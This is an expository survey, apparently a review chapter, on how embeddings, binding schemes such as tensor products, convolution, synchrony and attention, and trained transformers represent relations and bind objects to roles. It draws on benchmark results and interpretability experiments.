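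If a translation model's vectors for "mother" and "brother" add up to its vector for "maternal uncle", the model can infer that somebody's mother's brother is their maternal uncle without having seen that case. But addition gives the same total in either order, so the model must also infer that somebody's brother's mother is their maternal uncle. Charpenay and Schockaert show that any rule that chains two relations in a translation model also applies to those relations in the opposite order.

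Removing the upper limit of the band turns a translation into a comparison, so that one parcel is heavier than another whenever its score is higher. Because numbers are ordered, the parcels are ordered too. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) uses several scores for each item, and x falls under y when every score of x is at least as large as the corresponding score of y. With "animal" at (1, 1), "cat" at (3, 1) and "dog" at (1, 3), cats and dogs are both animals but neither is a kind of the other, so the format can represent trees as well as chains. The penalty for claiming that x falls under y is ‖max(0, y − x)‖², which is zero exactly when the order holds.

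Order-embeddings were tested on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, by withholding 4,000 of its 838,073 "is a kind of" pairs and mixing them with false ones. Applying transitivity to the known pairs classified 88.2 per cent correctly, and order-embeddings reached 90.6 per cent. Replacing the order comparison with a more general learned relation lowered accuracy to 86.3 per cent, below transitivity alone. So a format that can only represent orders helped the model to fill in an order from incomplete data, but the gain over transitivity was small because most of the withheld pairs follow from the known ones.

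A comparison of scores can represent little besides orderings. If "married to" meant having the higher score, each spouse would have to outscore the other, which is impossible. In a ring, each member would have to outscore the next and the last would have to outscore the first, which is also impossible.

Later embeddings can represent some of these relations. RotatE treats each pair of numbers in an entity's vector as a point in a plane, and a relation turns each point by a fixed angle. "Married to" can be a half-turn, which puts spouses on opposite sides of the origin, and "the day after" can be a seventh of a turn. Angles add up to the same total in either order, so the problem with uncles remains. RotatE also can't represent transitive relations, because turning twice has the same effect as turning once only if the angle is zero.

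Song and colleagues add a projection, which flattens each point onto a line. Projecting a second time changes nothing, which is the property transitivity needs. Two different entities, h and t, can be related because their projections coincide. On the hardest task in Countries, a small dataset about which countries lie in which regions, their model scored 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for RotatE. But *HousE* (2022) shows that this method also makes the relation symmetric, since if the projection of h equals the projection of t, the reverse is also true. A model that learns "located in" this way and places France in Europe must also place Europe in France. The near-perfect score suggests that the benchmark hardly penalises this error.

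Charpenay and Schockaert represent a relation as a region. In each coordinate, the first entity has a number x and the second a number y, and the relation holds if the point (x, y) falls inside the region. If the only limits are on x, on y and on y − x, the region is a hexagon, and any hexagon that represents "married to" also makes each married person their own spouse. If (x, y) and (y, x) are both inside, then y − x and x − y are both within the limits, so 0, which lies halfway between them, is too. The point (x, x) is therefore also inside. Adding limits on x + y makes the region an octagon, which can avoid this. For example, if one couple is at 3 and −3 and another at 5 and −5, the limit x + y = 0 holds for each couple but not for a person paired with themselves. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that octagons can represent any knowledge graph.

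If the equations hold exactly and every object keeps a vector of its own, the formats compare as follows.

| Format | "Married to" | "Heavier than" | "The day after" | "In the same family as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | no | no | no | no |
| Comparison of scores | no | yes | no | no |
| Rotation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rotation after projection | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Octagon | yes | yes | yes | yes |

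Octagons can represent every kind of relation in the table, but using them does not guarantee that a particular relation will have the right properties. An octagon is transitive, for example, only if its limits satisfy certain inequalities, so the model has to learn such limits or its designers have to impose them. Charpenay and Schockaert see the option of imposing them as a main attraction, because a designer can use the inequalities to write a known rule directly into the model.

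But none of these embeddings provides dynamic binding. Van Steenkiste and colleagues object that training adapts the vectors to the relation, which fixes roles and bindings before the system runs. In the WordNet experiment, each concept's vector comes from a lookup table, so a new concept has no vector. If somebody weighs two parcels after training, a graph network can take the result as a new edge, but an embedding model would need more training.

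### Chaining relations

Tests of combinatorial generalisation therefore give a model the facts at run time and require it to work out what follows from them. This is a different skill from predicting missing facts. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) reports that models good at one tend to be poor at the other, because filling gaps in a knowledge graph often means guessing from statistical regularities.

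Each update of a graph network moves information along one edge, so a chain of eight facts takes eight updates. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) shows this with a small transformer that applies the same block repeatedly and lets each node attend only to its neighbours. The model was trained to determine whether a path led from one node to another, using paths of one to five edges. With enough repetitions it was always correct on paths of up to eight edges, but with one repetition too few its accuracy fell to chance. At ten edges it failed regardless of the number of repetitions, although a wider version reached 84 per cent. A graph network with a fixed number of layers was at chance on every length beyond the training range.

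CLUTRR, a 2019 benchmark, tests reasoning over chains of family relations. For example, if a is the brother of b, b is the daughter of c and c is the brother of d, a model should infer that a is d's nephew. Training examples take at most four steps of inference and test examples up to ten, so the test uses familiar relations in longer combinations. Standard graph networks did poorly on the longer chains. Conditional Theorem Provers, a 2020 method based on learned logical rules, was almost perfect, and several faster methods have since done well.

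Das and colleagues argue that the benchmark made this too easy. Every CLUTRR problem reduces to finding one path between two people and merging neighbouring relations until a single one is left, and the successful models have that procedure built in. Their own benchmark, NoRA, includes problems that need information from outside the path. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve, and the question is whether Mary lives in Rome. The rules are that schoolmates are underage and that underage children live with their parents, so she does. Eve is not on any path between Mary and Rome, but the fact that John goes to school with her is needed to show that he is underage.

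Das and colleagues counted the facts in a derivation that lie off every direct path. They trained models on problems with at most two such facts, then tested them on problems with three or more. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right relations. The best models, both transformer variants, scored 90 per cent on new problems like those in training. On problems with more off-path facts, no model scored above 6 per cent, or above 11 per cent in a version without ambiguous facts. Graph networks did poorly even on problems like those in training, which Das and colleagues attributed to the networks' bias towards paths.

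A model might fail such a test because the training examples do not contain what it needs. To rule this out, Das and colleagues built a second version in which every test problem combines training problems with the names changed. The models still failed on off-path reasoning.

They also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no training on NoRA but received all the rules and two worked examples in its prompt. It was nearly perfect when every relevant fact lay on a path. With three off-path facts, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it solved none of the problems that needed seven steps. Since o3 had been given the rules, the difficulty lay in applying them. It did slightly better on some longer problems, but only because those had shortcuts.

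*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer chains, but with only one kind of relation. A program takes a random walk on a grid, without visiting any point twice, and describes each step in a sentence such as "B is to the left of A". The model then has to identify which of eight directions one point lies in, relative to another. Each sentence describes a displacement and the answer depends on the sum of these displacements, so the translation format suits this task exactly.

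Models saw five solved examples of up to ten steps, and then stories of up to 100 steps. GPT-4o's accuracy was 99 per cent on one step, 60 per cent on two and 21 per cent on ten. The reasoning model o4-mini got 52 per cent on ten steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on longer stories than the other models, but their accuracy dropped considerably at 50 steps and was close to guessing at 100. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better.

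Long chains test reliability as well as the ability to combine relations. McPheat and colleagues asked models only to translate each story into logical facts, and left the reasoning to an error-free program. With 100-step stories, o4-mini's translations led to the right answer half the time. One wrong sentence can spoil a whole story, so an error in about seven sentences per thousand would produce that result. Part of the drop in accuracy with length may therefore come from accumulated small errors. Reasoning models also tended to decline to answer long problems, which counted as an error.

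Chen's work includes a chained task with a similar structure. Each "parent" step counts +1 and each "child" step −1, and the model judges whether a proposed relation matches the total. Small transformers trained from scratch on chains of two to five steps were about 83 per cent accurate at those lengths and about 60 per cent accurate on longer chains, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

McPheat and colleagues also replaced the direction words with invented ones, after showing the model stories in both versions. This tests whether a model can attach a new name to a familiar relation and then reason with it. With the invented words, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 99 to 51 per cent on single steps and from 52 to 26 per cent on ten steps. Accuracy therefore fell by about half between one step and ten with either set of words. The main difficulty with the invented words seems to have been learning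 their meanings rather than chaining them, although the results with those words come from a single run.

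## Ways to bind an object to a role at run time

To represent that Ann is taller than Bob, a system has to bind each of them to a role at run time. A binding mechanism must be able to create a binding, read it (usually by finding the filler of a given role) and undo it when the facts change, all without altering the codes for the role and the filler.

### Tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on neural networks prompted Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, to work out how a network could represent structures using only multiplication and addition. Every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and keeps all the products. To hold several bindings, it adds the resulting grids together:

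M = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i.

Here f_i is a filler, r_i is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which for two vectors is the grid of all pairwise products of their entries.

Let Ann be (1, 2), Bob (3, 1), the taller role (1, 0) and the shorter role (0, 1). Each number in the filler gets a row and each number in the role gets a column. Written row by row, Ann as the taller person is [[1, 0], [2, 0]] and Bob as the shorter person is [[0, 3], [0, 1]]. The sum is

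M = [[1, 3], [2, 1]].

To find out who is taller, the network multiplies M by the taller role's vector, (1, 0). The top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is Ann's vector. Multiplying M by the shorter role's vector, (0, 1), gives (3, 1), which is Bob's. If Bob were taller, M would be [[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Adding the two people's vectors gives (4, 3) in both cases, so the sum doesn't show who is taller.

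Subtracting a binding's grid undoes the binding. Removing Ann's grid leaves [[0, 3], [0, 1]]. Reading the taller role now gives (0, 0), so the role is empty and somebody else can fill it. The vectors for Ann, Bob and the roles do not change.

Some operations on M need no information about the fillers. Multiplying M by [[0, 1], [1, 0]] swaps its columns, which turns "Ann is taller than Bob" into "Bob is taller than Ann". The same four weights do this for any two people, including people who never appeared in training. Smolensky proves similar results for lists and trees. One fixed linear map removes the first item from a list and moves every later item forward by one role, whatever the items are.

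In a network, each product needs its own unit. These units can add up bindings that arrive one after another, and with extra sets of filler and role units the network can create several bindings at once. The number of bindings it can create at a time is therefore separate from the number it can hold. Smolensky thinks the same is true of human vision, which holds a very large number of bindings between properties and places but creates only those for a small region in any 50 milliseconds or so.

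### Crosstalk

Reading M was exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose that the shorter role is (0.6, 0.8) instead. Then M is [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]], and multiplying it by the taller role's vector returns (2.8, 2.6), which is Ann's vector plus 0.6 times Bob's. This interference is crosstalk. Its size depends on the dot product of the two role vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. In general, reading role i with its own vector mixes in the filler of role j with a weight, relative to the right filler, of

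(r_i · r_j) / (r_i · r_i).

Reading with a role's dual vector removes the crosstalk. This vector has a dot product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. For the taller role it is (1, −0.75), whose dot product with the other role is 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The top row of M then gives 2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, which is Ann again. Smolensky proves that this method is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A simple network can learn the dual vectors.

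The same method also finds which role Ann fills. Her dual vector with respect to Bob is (−0.2, 0.6), and multiplying the columns of M by it gives (1, 0), the vector for the taller role. If Ann filled two roles, the result would be the sum of their vectors.

Exact reading amplifies errors when the role vectors are similar. If the shorter role is (0.96, 0.28), for example, the taller role's dual vector is about (1, −3.43), which more than triples any error in the second column of M. If there are more roles than numbers in each vector, the role vectors cannot be linearly independent, so some crosstalk is unavoidable.

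Smolensky estimates how many bindings the network can hold before the expected interference is as large as the right answer, assuming role vectors of length one that point in random directions. The limit grows with the square root of the number of elements in each role vector, from about 13 bindings with 100 elements to about 26 with 400. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the sizes of errors that would partly cancel. Retrieval gets gradually worse as bindings accumulate, whereas a network with a fixed number of slots cannot store another item once its slots are full.

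### Objections to tensor products

Fixed slots are a kind of tensor product. If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of M is a slot for the taller person and the second is for the shorter. If the fillers are also one-hot, M has one unit for each pairing of filler and role, which is a conjunctive code.

Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, object that tensor products don't reliably preserve the similarity between an object in one role and the same object in another. The dot product of the grids for Ann as taller and Ann as shorter is the dot product of Ann's vector with itself, which is 5, times the dot product of the two roles. If the roles are at right angles, that is 5 × 0 = 0, so the grids have no similarity. If the shorter role is (0.6, 0.8), it is 5 × 0.6 = 3, but the same 0.6 is also the weight of the crosstalk. Hummel and Holyoak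 conclude that a conjunctive code can preserve more similarity only by recording the bindings less well.

This trade-off matters for a network that works directly on M. A network that first reads out a role's filler gets (1, 2) for Ann from either role, and can use the same weights for her in both. So whether tensor products provide role-filler independence depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

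A single grid can also mix up separate facts. If it holds both "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Cat is taller than Dan", it records only that Ann and Cat are the taller ones and Bob and Dan the shorter ones, which fits "Ann is taller than Dan" and "Cat is taller than Bob" equally well. Smolensky describes the same confusion for pairs of letters. One remedy is to make the other person part of the role. Ann then fills the role "taller than Bob", which is the product of a vector for "taller than" and the vector for Bob. The record becomes a three-way product, and its size grows quickly as the relation takes more arguments.

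Nested facts cause similar growth. In "Sam knows that John loves Mary", the proposition "John loves Mary" fills a role in another proposition. The grid of numbers representing it can serve as a filler, but if each object is represented by 100 numbers and each role by ten, a simple proposition takes 1,000 numbers, a proposition about a proposition takes 10,000, and the next level takes 100,000.

Smolensky expected designers to supply the vectors for roles and fillers, because the learning rules of 1990 seemed too weak to find good representations of language. He also argued that if networks eventually learned such representations, researchers would still need this kind of analysis to explain them.

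### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids the growth by squeezing each grid back to the size of a single vector. Circular convolution takes two vectors of n numbers, c and x, and returns n numbers,

t_j = Σ_k c_k x_(j−k),

where the subscripts wrap round, so that position −1 is the last one. This amounts to adding up the grid of products along its diagonals. For Ann and Bob with the original roles, [[1, 3], [2, 1]] becomes (1 + 1, 3 + 2) = (2, 5). The opposite fact becomes (5, 2), so the code still distinguishes them.

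To read the filler of a role, the network convolves the sum with the role's approximate inverse, which keeps the role's first number in place and reverses the order of the rest. This gives the filler plus noise. For the taller role, (1, 0), the approximate inverse is also (1, 0), and the result is (2, 5), which is Ann's vector, (1, 2), plus a larger error, (1, 3). Two numbers are far too few, and convolution memories typically use hundreds or thousands, drawn at random with an average of zero, so that most of the error terms cancel.

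Even then, the result is a noisy vector, good enough to recognise the filler but not to reconstruct it accurately. The system also needs a clean-up memory, which holds every item it might have to retrieve and returns the one closest to the noisy vector. If an object is missing from this memory, the system can at best report that nothing matches, and may instead return a familiar object that resembles it. The system therefore has to add new objects to the memory as it meets them.

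Plate gives an approximate formula for the length that the vectors need. To hold k pairs, with m candidates in the clean-up memory and a probability q of at least one error,

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / (30q⁴)).

With vectors of 512 numbers and 1,024 candidates, the error rate is about 0.1 per cent for three pairs and 3.5 per cent for six.

A proposition in this scheme is a vector of the same length as an object, so it can fill a role in another proposition without taking up more space. Plate tried this with vectors of 512 numbers. Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for eating, Mark convolved with the role of eater, and the fish convolved with the role of thing eaten. The vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" used that sum as a filler. When Plate read out the eater from the simple sentence, the result had a dot product of 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41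 with Paul. John and Paul scored fairly high because all three vectors include the features of a person. Reading the eater straight out of the longer sentence gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, so the answer was correct, but by a small margin. The margin returned to its earlier size when Plate first retrieved the inner sentence, cleaned it up and read the eater from the clean copy. For an empty role, such as the thing eaten in "John ate", no item scored above 0.07.

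The vectors also allow rough comparisons between sentences without decoding. "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", even though "The fish saw John" contains the same words.

Some nested structures are ambiguous because the order of convolution makes no difference. Suppose A's causing B caused C to cause D. B is the effect within the cause, and C is the cause within the effect. These two roles have the same combined code, so using it to retrieve a filler returns a mixture of B and C. Shuffling the numbers in the two inputs differently before convolving them removes the ambiguity.

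Reversing a convolution is also usually only approximate. Plate shows how to store a stack, a pile of items with access only to the top one, by convolving everything below the top with a fixed vector. Removing the top item means reversing that convolution, so the lower items deteriorate each time something is added and removed. Exact inverses exist, but for most vectors they magnify noise, much as dual vectors do when roles are similar. A special class of vectors avoids this because their approximate inverse is exact.

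Convolution itself involves no learning, but gradients can pass back through it, so training can shape its input vectors. Plate built the vectors in his simulation from random ones.

### Firing in synchrony

Hummel and Holyoak keep the codes for roles and fillers separate and record the binding in the timing of the activity. To represent "John loves Mary", LISA, their model of analogy, fires the units for John together with those for the lover role, then the units for Mary together with those for the beloved role, and keeps alternating between the two groups. For "Mary loves John", it pairs the same units differently. Hummel and Holyoak argue that dynamic binding always needs a tag that is independent of how strongly a unit fires, because the strength already carries other information.

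In LISA's long-term memory, each proposition has its own unit. Below it is a unit for each pair of role and filler, and these units form the conjunctive layer mentioned earlier. Below them are separate units for the roles and the objects, which connect to shared units for features such as "human" or "emotion". When the proposition's unit becomes active, it excites the units for its pairs, which inhibit one another, and random noise determines which wins first. The winner activates its role and its object, and through them their features, until an inhibitory unit shuts it down and another pair takes a turn. The output is a sequence of feature patterns, and propositions in other stories respond if they share those features.

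Binding by synchrony ends when the firing stops, so it is undone automatically but cannot store anything for long. LISA uses synchrony only for the facts it is working on and stores facts permanently in conjunctive units. Hummel and Holyoak note that severe amnesia prevents people from forming lasting memories but doesn't destroy their ability to reason, which fits the idea that reasoning and long-term storage use different kinds of binding.

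The number of role-filler pairs that can take turns firing is limited to the length of a cycle divided by the time for which each group fires. Recordings from the visual systems of cats and monkeys suggest a limit of four to six. LISA can also handle only one level of nesting at a time. In "Sam knows that John loves Mary", John and Mary have to fire at different times to stay distinct, but they have to fire together to represent what Sam knows. LISA therefore processes the sentence in two passes, one for "Sam knows X" and one for "John loves Mary".

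A similar difficulty arises if John loves Mary and Sam hates John. LISA represents roles by shared features, so activating "lover" and "hated" together with John would blend the two roles. A 1993 model by Shastri and Ajjanagadde can give an object several roles at the same moment, because each role and each object has its own single unit. However, single units don't capture similarity between roles or between objects.

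DORA, a descendant of LISA that can also learn relations from examples, uses a different pattern of timing. Doumas, Morrison and Richland (2018), in *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*, explain that each role in DORA fires directly before its filler. For a house that contains a square, the firing order is outside, house, inside, square. This order records which object fills which role, so a role never has to be active at the same time as its filler.

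Synchrony has more in common with tensor products than it appears to. Tesar and Smolensky (1994), in *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation*, draw a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each time slot in the cycle. For Ann and Bob, the grid is

(Ann + taller) ⊗ slot 1 + (Bob + shorter) ⊗ slot 2.

Synchrony uses time slots instead of role vectors to bind objects to roles. Ann is linked to the taller role because both are active in the same slot. If every role and every filler has its own unit, an ordinary tensor product needs one activation value for each role-filler pair, while synchrony needs one for each unit in each slot. With 50 roles, 100 objects and five slots, the tensor product needs 5,000 values and synchrony needs 750.

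Using different moments as slots makes a difference to a network that learns, although Tesar and Smolensky treat the use of time as a matter of implementation because 750 units could hold the same values at a single moment. The same weights process every moment, so what the network learns about Ann in one slot applies in the others. Using different groups of units as slots would bring back the earlier problem of untrained weights, unless the designers made the groups share weights.

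### Fast weights and external memory

Bindings can also reside in a network's weights. Smolensky points out that adding up grids of products is the same calculation as Hebbian learning, an old rule that strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. Unlike ordinary weights, fast weights change while the network is running, and the ordinary weights control how. A write takes a key vector k and a value vector v, a read takes a query vector q, and the two operations are

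W ← W + v kᵀ

output = W q.

Here v kᵀ is the tensor product of the value and the key. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values are Ann and Bob, W is the grid from the first example, [[1, 3], [2, 1]]. The results about crosstalk and capacity therefore also apply here, with keys in place of roles. With fast weights, the network can also learn to produce suitable keys and values, so nobody has to choose the role vectors. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) traces these models to work in 1992 by Schmidhuber, later one of the three proponents of the requirements.

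Plate argues that nesting is awkward in matrix memories generally, because they represent items as activity and associations as weights, so an association cannot easily become an item in another association.

A network with an external memory stores role-filler pairs separately instead of adding them together. The Neural Turing Machine (2014), for example, has a table of rows. It compares a query with the rows and reads their weighted average, giving the best matches the most weight. It can also overwrite a row, which makes replacing a filler simpler than with fast weights, where the network needs the old filler in order to subtract it. Rows don't interfere if one matches the query much better than the rest, but each new pair takes up more of the table. Reading and writing are differentiable, so ordinary training can teach a network when to do each.

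### Attention as a store of keys and values

Attention, the operation by which transformers pass information between tokens, has almost the same form. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The output for token i is

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, with α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d),

where d is the number of numbers in a key. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, turn the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Without softmax and the scaling by √d, the weight on token j is just q_i · k_j, and the output is

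Σ_j v_j (k_j · q_i) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_i = W q_i.

Attention without softmax uses the same formula as reading from fast weights, so it stores and reads bindings exactly as a tensor product does, with keys as roles and values as fillers.

With softmax, attention can return a blend of values even when the keys are orthogonal. For example, the key for taller could be (1, 0), with Ann as its value, and the key for shorter (0, 1), with Bob as its value. The query (1, 0) then has dot products of 1 and 0 with the keys. The weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the output is (1.66, 1.67), which mixes Ann and Bob. With a query ten times as long, the weight on Ann rises to 0.999 and the output is (1.00, 2.00). So near-orthogonal keys are not sufficient, and attention also has to be sparse, with nearly all the weight on one or a few tokens.

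Sparse attention can work with keys that are not at right angles. If the shorter key is (0.6, 0.8), the long query returns (1.11, 1.94) without a dual vector. This is much closer to Ann's vector than the (2.8, 2.6) from the tensor product.

According to Dhayalkar, attention closely matches binding when the keys are nearly orthogonal, attention is sparse and the vectors are normalised to keep their sizes consistent. Without normalisation, a key can receive the most attention just because it is long. The key (6, 8), for example, has a dot product of 6 with the query (1, 0), while the correct key has only 1. Transformers often violate these conditions. Their keys are not perfectly orthogonal, their attention may be spread over many tokens, and a single attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side) often does more than one job. Dhayalkar suggests this is why language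 models sometimes confuse variables or swap roles. The argument is theoretical, and the paper proposes tests but doesn't carry them out.

Attention also handles empty roles badly. If a query is for a role that nobody fills, and so is at right angles to both keys, softmax still gives each token a weight of one half. The output is (2, 1.5), halfway between the vectors for Ann and Bob, whereas a tensor product would return zeros. To avoid this, the network needs another token to attend to when nothing matches.

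The formula does not specify how an object gets its role. A token's key and value both come from the same vector, so Ann's token must already encode that she is the taller one. Suppose its vector is (1, 2, 1, 0), which is Ann's code followed by the code for the taller role. If the key matrix picks out the last two numbers and the value matrix the first two, attention reproduces the example, and Ann's value is the same whichever role she fills. If the value matrix also picks up part of the role code, or if an earlier layer has mixed the two codes, Ann's value depends on her role, and role-filler independence fails.

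In this arrangement, a token works like a time slot in synchrony, because it holds an object and its role together. An earlier layer has to put both into the token, using cues such as word order. Only experiments on trained transformers can show whether this happens.

In the table below, fillers have d numbers, roles or keys have m numbers, and there are k bindings.

| Design | Size | Exactness | Nesting | Can training learn it? |
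|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | d × m | Exact with dual vectors if the roles are linearly independent | Each level multiplies the size by m | Partly: the vectors, but not the multiplication |
| Circular convolution | d (with m = d) | Noisy, so it needs a clean-up memory | Fits in the same space, with more noise | Partly: the vectors, but not the convolution |
| Synchrony | One set of units, with about four to six time slots | No crosstalk between slots | One level at a time | Partly: DORA learns its roles, but the timing is built in |
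| Fast weights | d × m | As for tensor products | Awkward, because the record consists of weights | Partly: the keys and values, but not the update rule |
| External memory | k × (d + m) | Close if one row matches far better than the rest | A value from one row can be the query for another | Yes: what to read and write, and when |
| Attention | k × (d + m) | Close if keys are near-orthogonal and attention is sparse | An output can supply the query in a later layer | Yes: the matrices for queries, keys and values |

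## How trained transformers bind entities

Attention can store bindings, but only if training produces suitable queries, keys and values. Researchers test whether it does by tracing how trained language models answer very simple questions. One example prompt is "Box A contains an apple, box B contains a banana. What does box B contain?" To answer "banana", a model has to represent contains(B, banana) at run time, because the fact appears only in the prompt. Papers on the subject call the boxes entities and their contents attributes. Most of the experiments used similar sentences with other names and objects, so the box examples below often replace the original wording.

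Each token in a transformer has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads carry information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones. After the last layer, the stream at the final token determines the model's next word.

In a causal intervention, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other. If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the model uses that vector the way the hypothesis describes.

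### A shared tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks each pair with a binding ID, a tag that doesn't depend on what the pair consists of. Box A and the apple get tag 1, and box B and the banana get tag 2. To answer the question, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches the tag of box B. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the content:

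entity e in pair k: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute a in pair k: f_A(a) + b_A(k).

Here f_E and f_A give the content vectors, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the two halves of tag k. Each token keeps its own vector, so the vectors for the apple and the banana are never added together, whereas adding the codes for the red square and the blue triangle destroyed their bindings. The tag also records which fact an item belongs to. A single tensor product loses this information when it holds two facts about the same relation.

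Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-30B, with sentences about people living in the capitals of various countries. Translated to the box example, they replaced the apple's vector with that of a cherry from the first pair of another prompt. The model then answered that box A contained a cherry, and its answer about box B stayed the same. They also altered the tokens' position information so that the apple and the banana in effect swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was matching something in the vectors, not their positions in the text.

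Feng and Steinhardt also changed the tags while leaving the content alone. They subtracted the first pair's vectors from the second pair's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancels the content and leaves roughly tag 2 minus tag 1. Adding this difference to the apple's vector and subtracting it from the banana's should exchange their tags, so that the apple is paired with box B. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Exchanging the boxes' tags had the same effect. When both were exchanged, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

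Tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent, the model was 88 per cent accurate with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruits and 71 per cent with tags from one about coloured shapes. Accuracy was only 47 per cent with tags from short biographies, in which each attribute is several tokens long. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task that the model solved another way. Their interventions also kept the rest of the stored context frozen, so they show how a model uses the tags but not how it assigns them.

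Binding fails when two tags are too similar. As Feng and Steinhardt moved one tag's vector towards the other's, accuracy on two pairs fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. A long list therefore needs many tags that the model can distinguish.

### Three signals for one answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a tag, the ordering ID, that records whether an item came first or second. Attention uses this tag in a step they call a lookback. To find the banana in box B, the model copies the box's tag to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the banana's token, which also holds the information that the item is a banana. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the end of the question. Attention matches the pointer (the query) with the address (the key) and retrieves the banana (the value).

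A pointer could contain something other than an order number, though. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three signals. For the question about box B, a positional signal points to the second pair, a lexical signal points to whatever goes with box B, and a reflexive signal points directly to the banana.

A language model needs the reflexive signal because its attention only reaches backwards in the text, even though pointing at the answer would seem to require already having it. Suppose the text mentions box B and then the banana it contains. The banana's token can store information about box B, but box B's token can't store anything about the banana, which the model has not read yet. To answer "Which box contains the banana?", the model therefore has to use the banana to obtain a pointer to box B, and then follow that pointer.

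To separate the signals, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each signal would lead to a different answer. For example, the first prompt might be "Box A contains an apple, box B a banana, box C a cherry and box D a date. What does box D contain?" and the second "Box B contains an apple, box A a cherry, box C a banana and box D a date. What does box A contain?" The correct answers are the date and the cherry. The researchers copied the vector at the final token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

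| Signal | What the copied pointer means | Answer to the first prompt | Where the signal matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | banana | start and end of the list |
| Lexical | whatever goes with box A | apple | middle of the list, if the answer comes last in its group |
| Reflexive | the cherry | cherry | middle of the list, if the answer comes first in its group |

They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern was the same throughout. With 20 groups of entities in the prompt, the positional signal controlled the answer almost entirely for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. There the signal was imprecise, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one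 it indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals remained precise, and the models used both when the answer was the middle item of a group of three.

The copied vector might have contained the cherry itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second prompts whose answer did not appear in the first prompt. The model would still give that answer if the vector contained it, but not if the vector contained only a pointer. The model did not give the answer, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval.

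They then wrote down a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. The two other weights also vary with the position of the group. When the formula was fitted to Gemma-2-2B on one task, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 with the model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact positional signal on its own scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Dropping the lexical term hardly changed the score when the answer came first in its group but lowered it to 0.75 when the answer came last. Dropping the reflexive term lowered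 the score when the answer came first but hardly changed it when the answer came last.

The positional signal is the closest to a tag that works for any objects. The other two signals depend on which objects are present, so in long lists models rely heavily on signals tied to particular items. These experiments never repeated an entity within a prompt, so they don't show what happens when two boxes have the same name.

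Adding filler sentences between the groups changed little at first. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Changing the contents and following chains

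Dynamic binding also requires a system to be able to change its bindings. Suppose the box prompt continues with "Swap the contents of box A and box B", and the question is again about box B. A model could update its record as soon as it reads about the swap, so that the apple is now bound to box B. Or it could leave the record unchanged and look up box A instead when it reaches the question.

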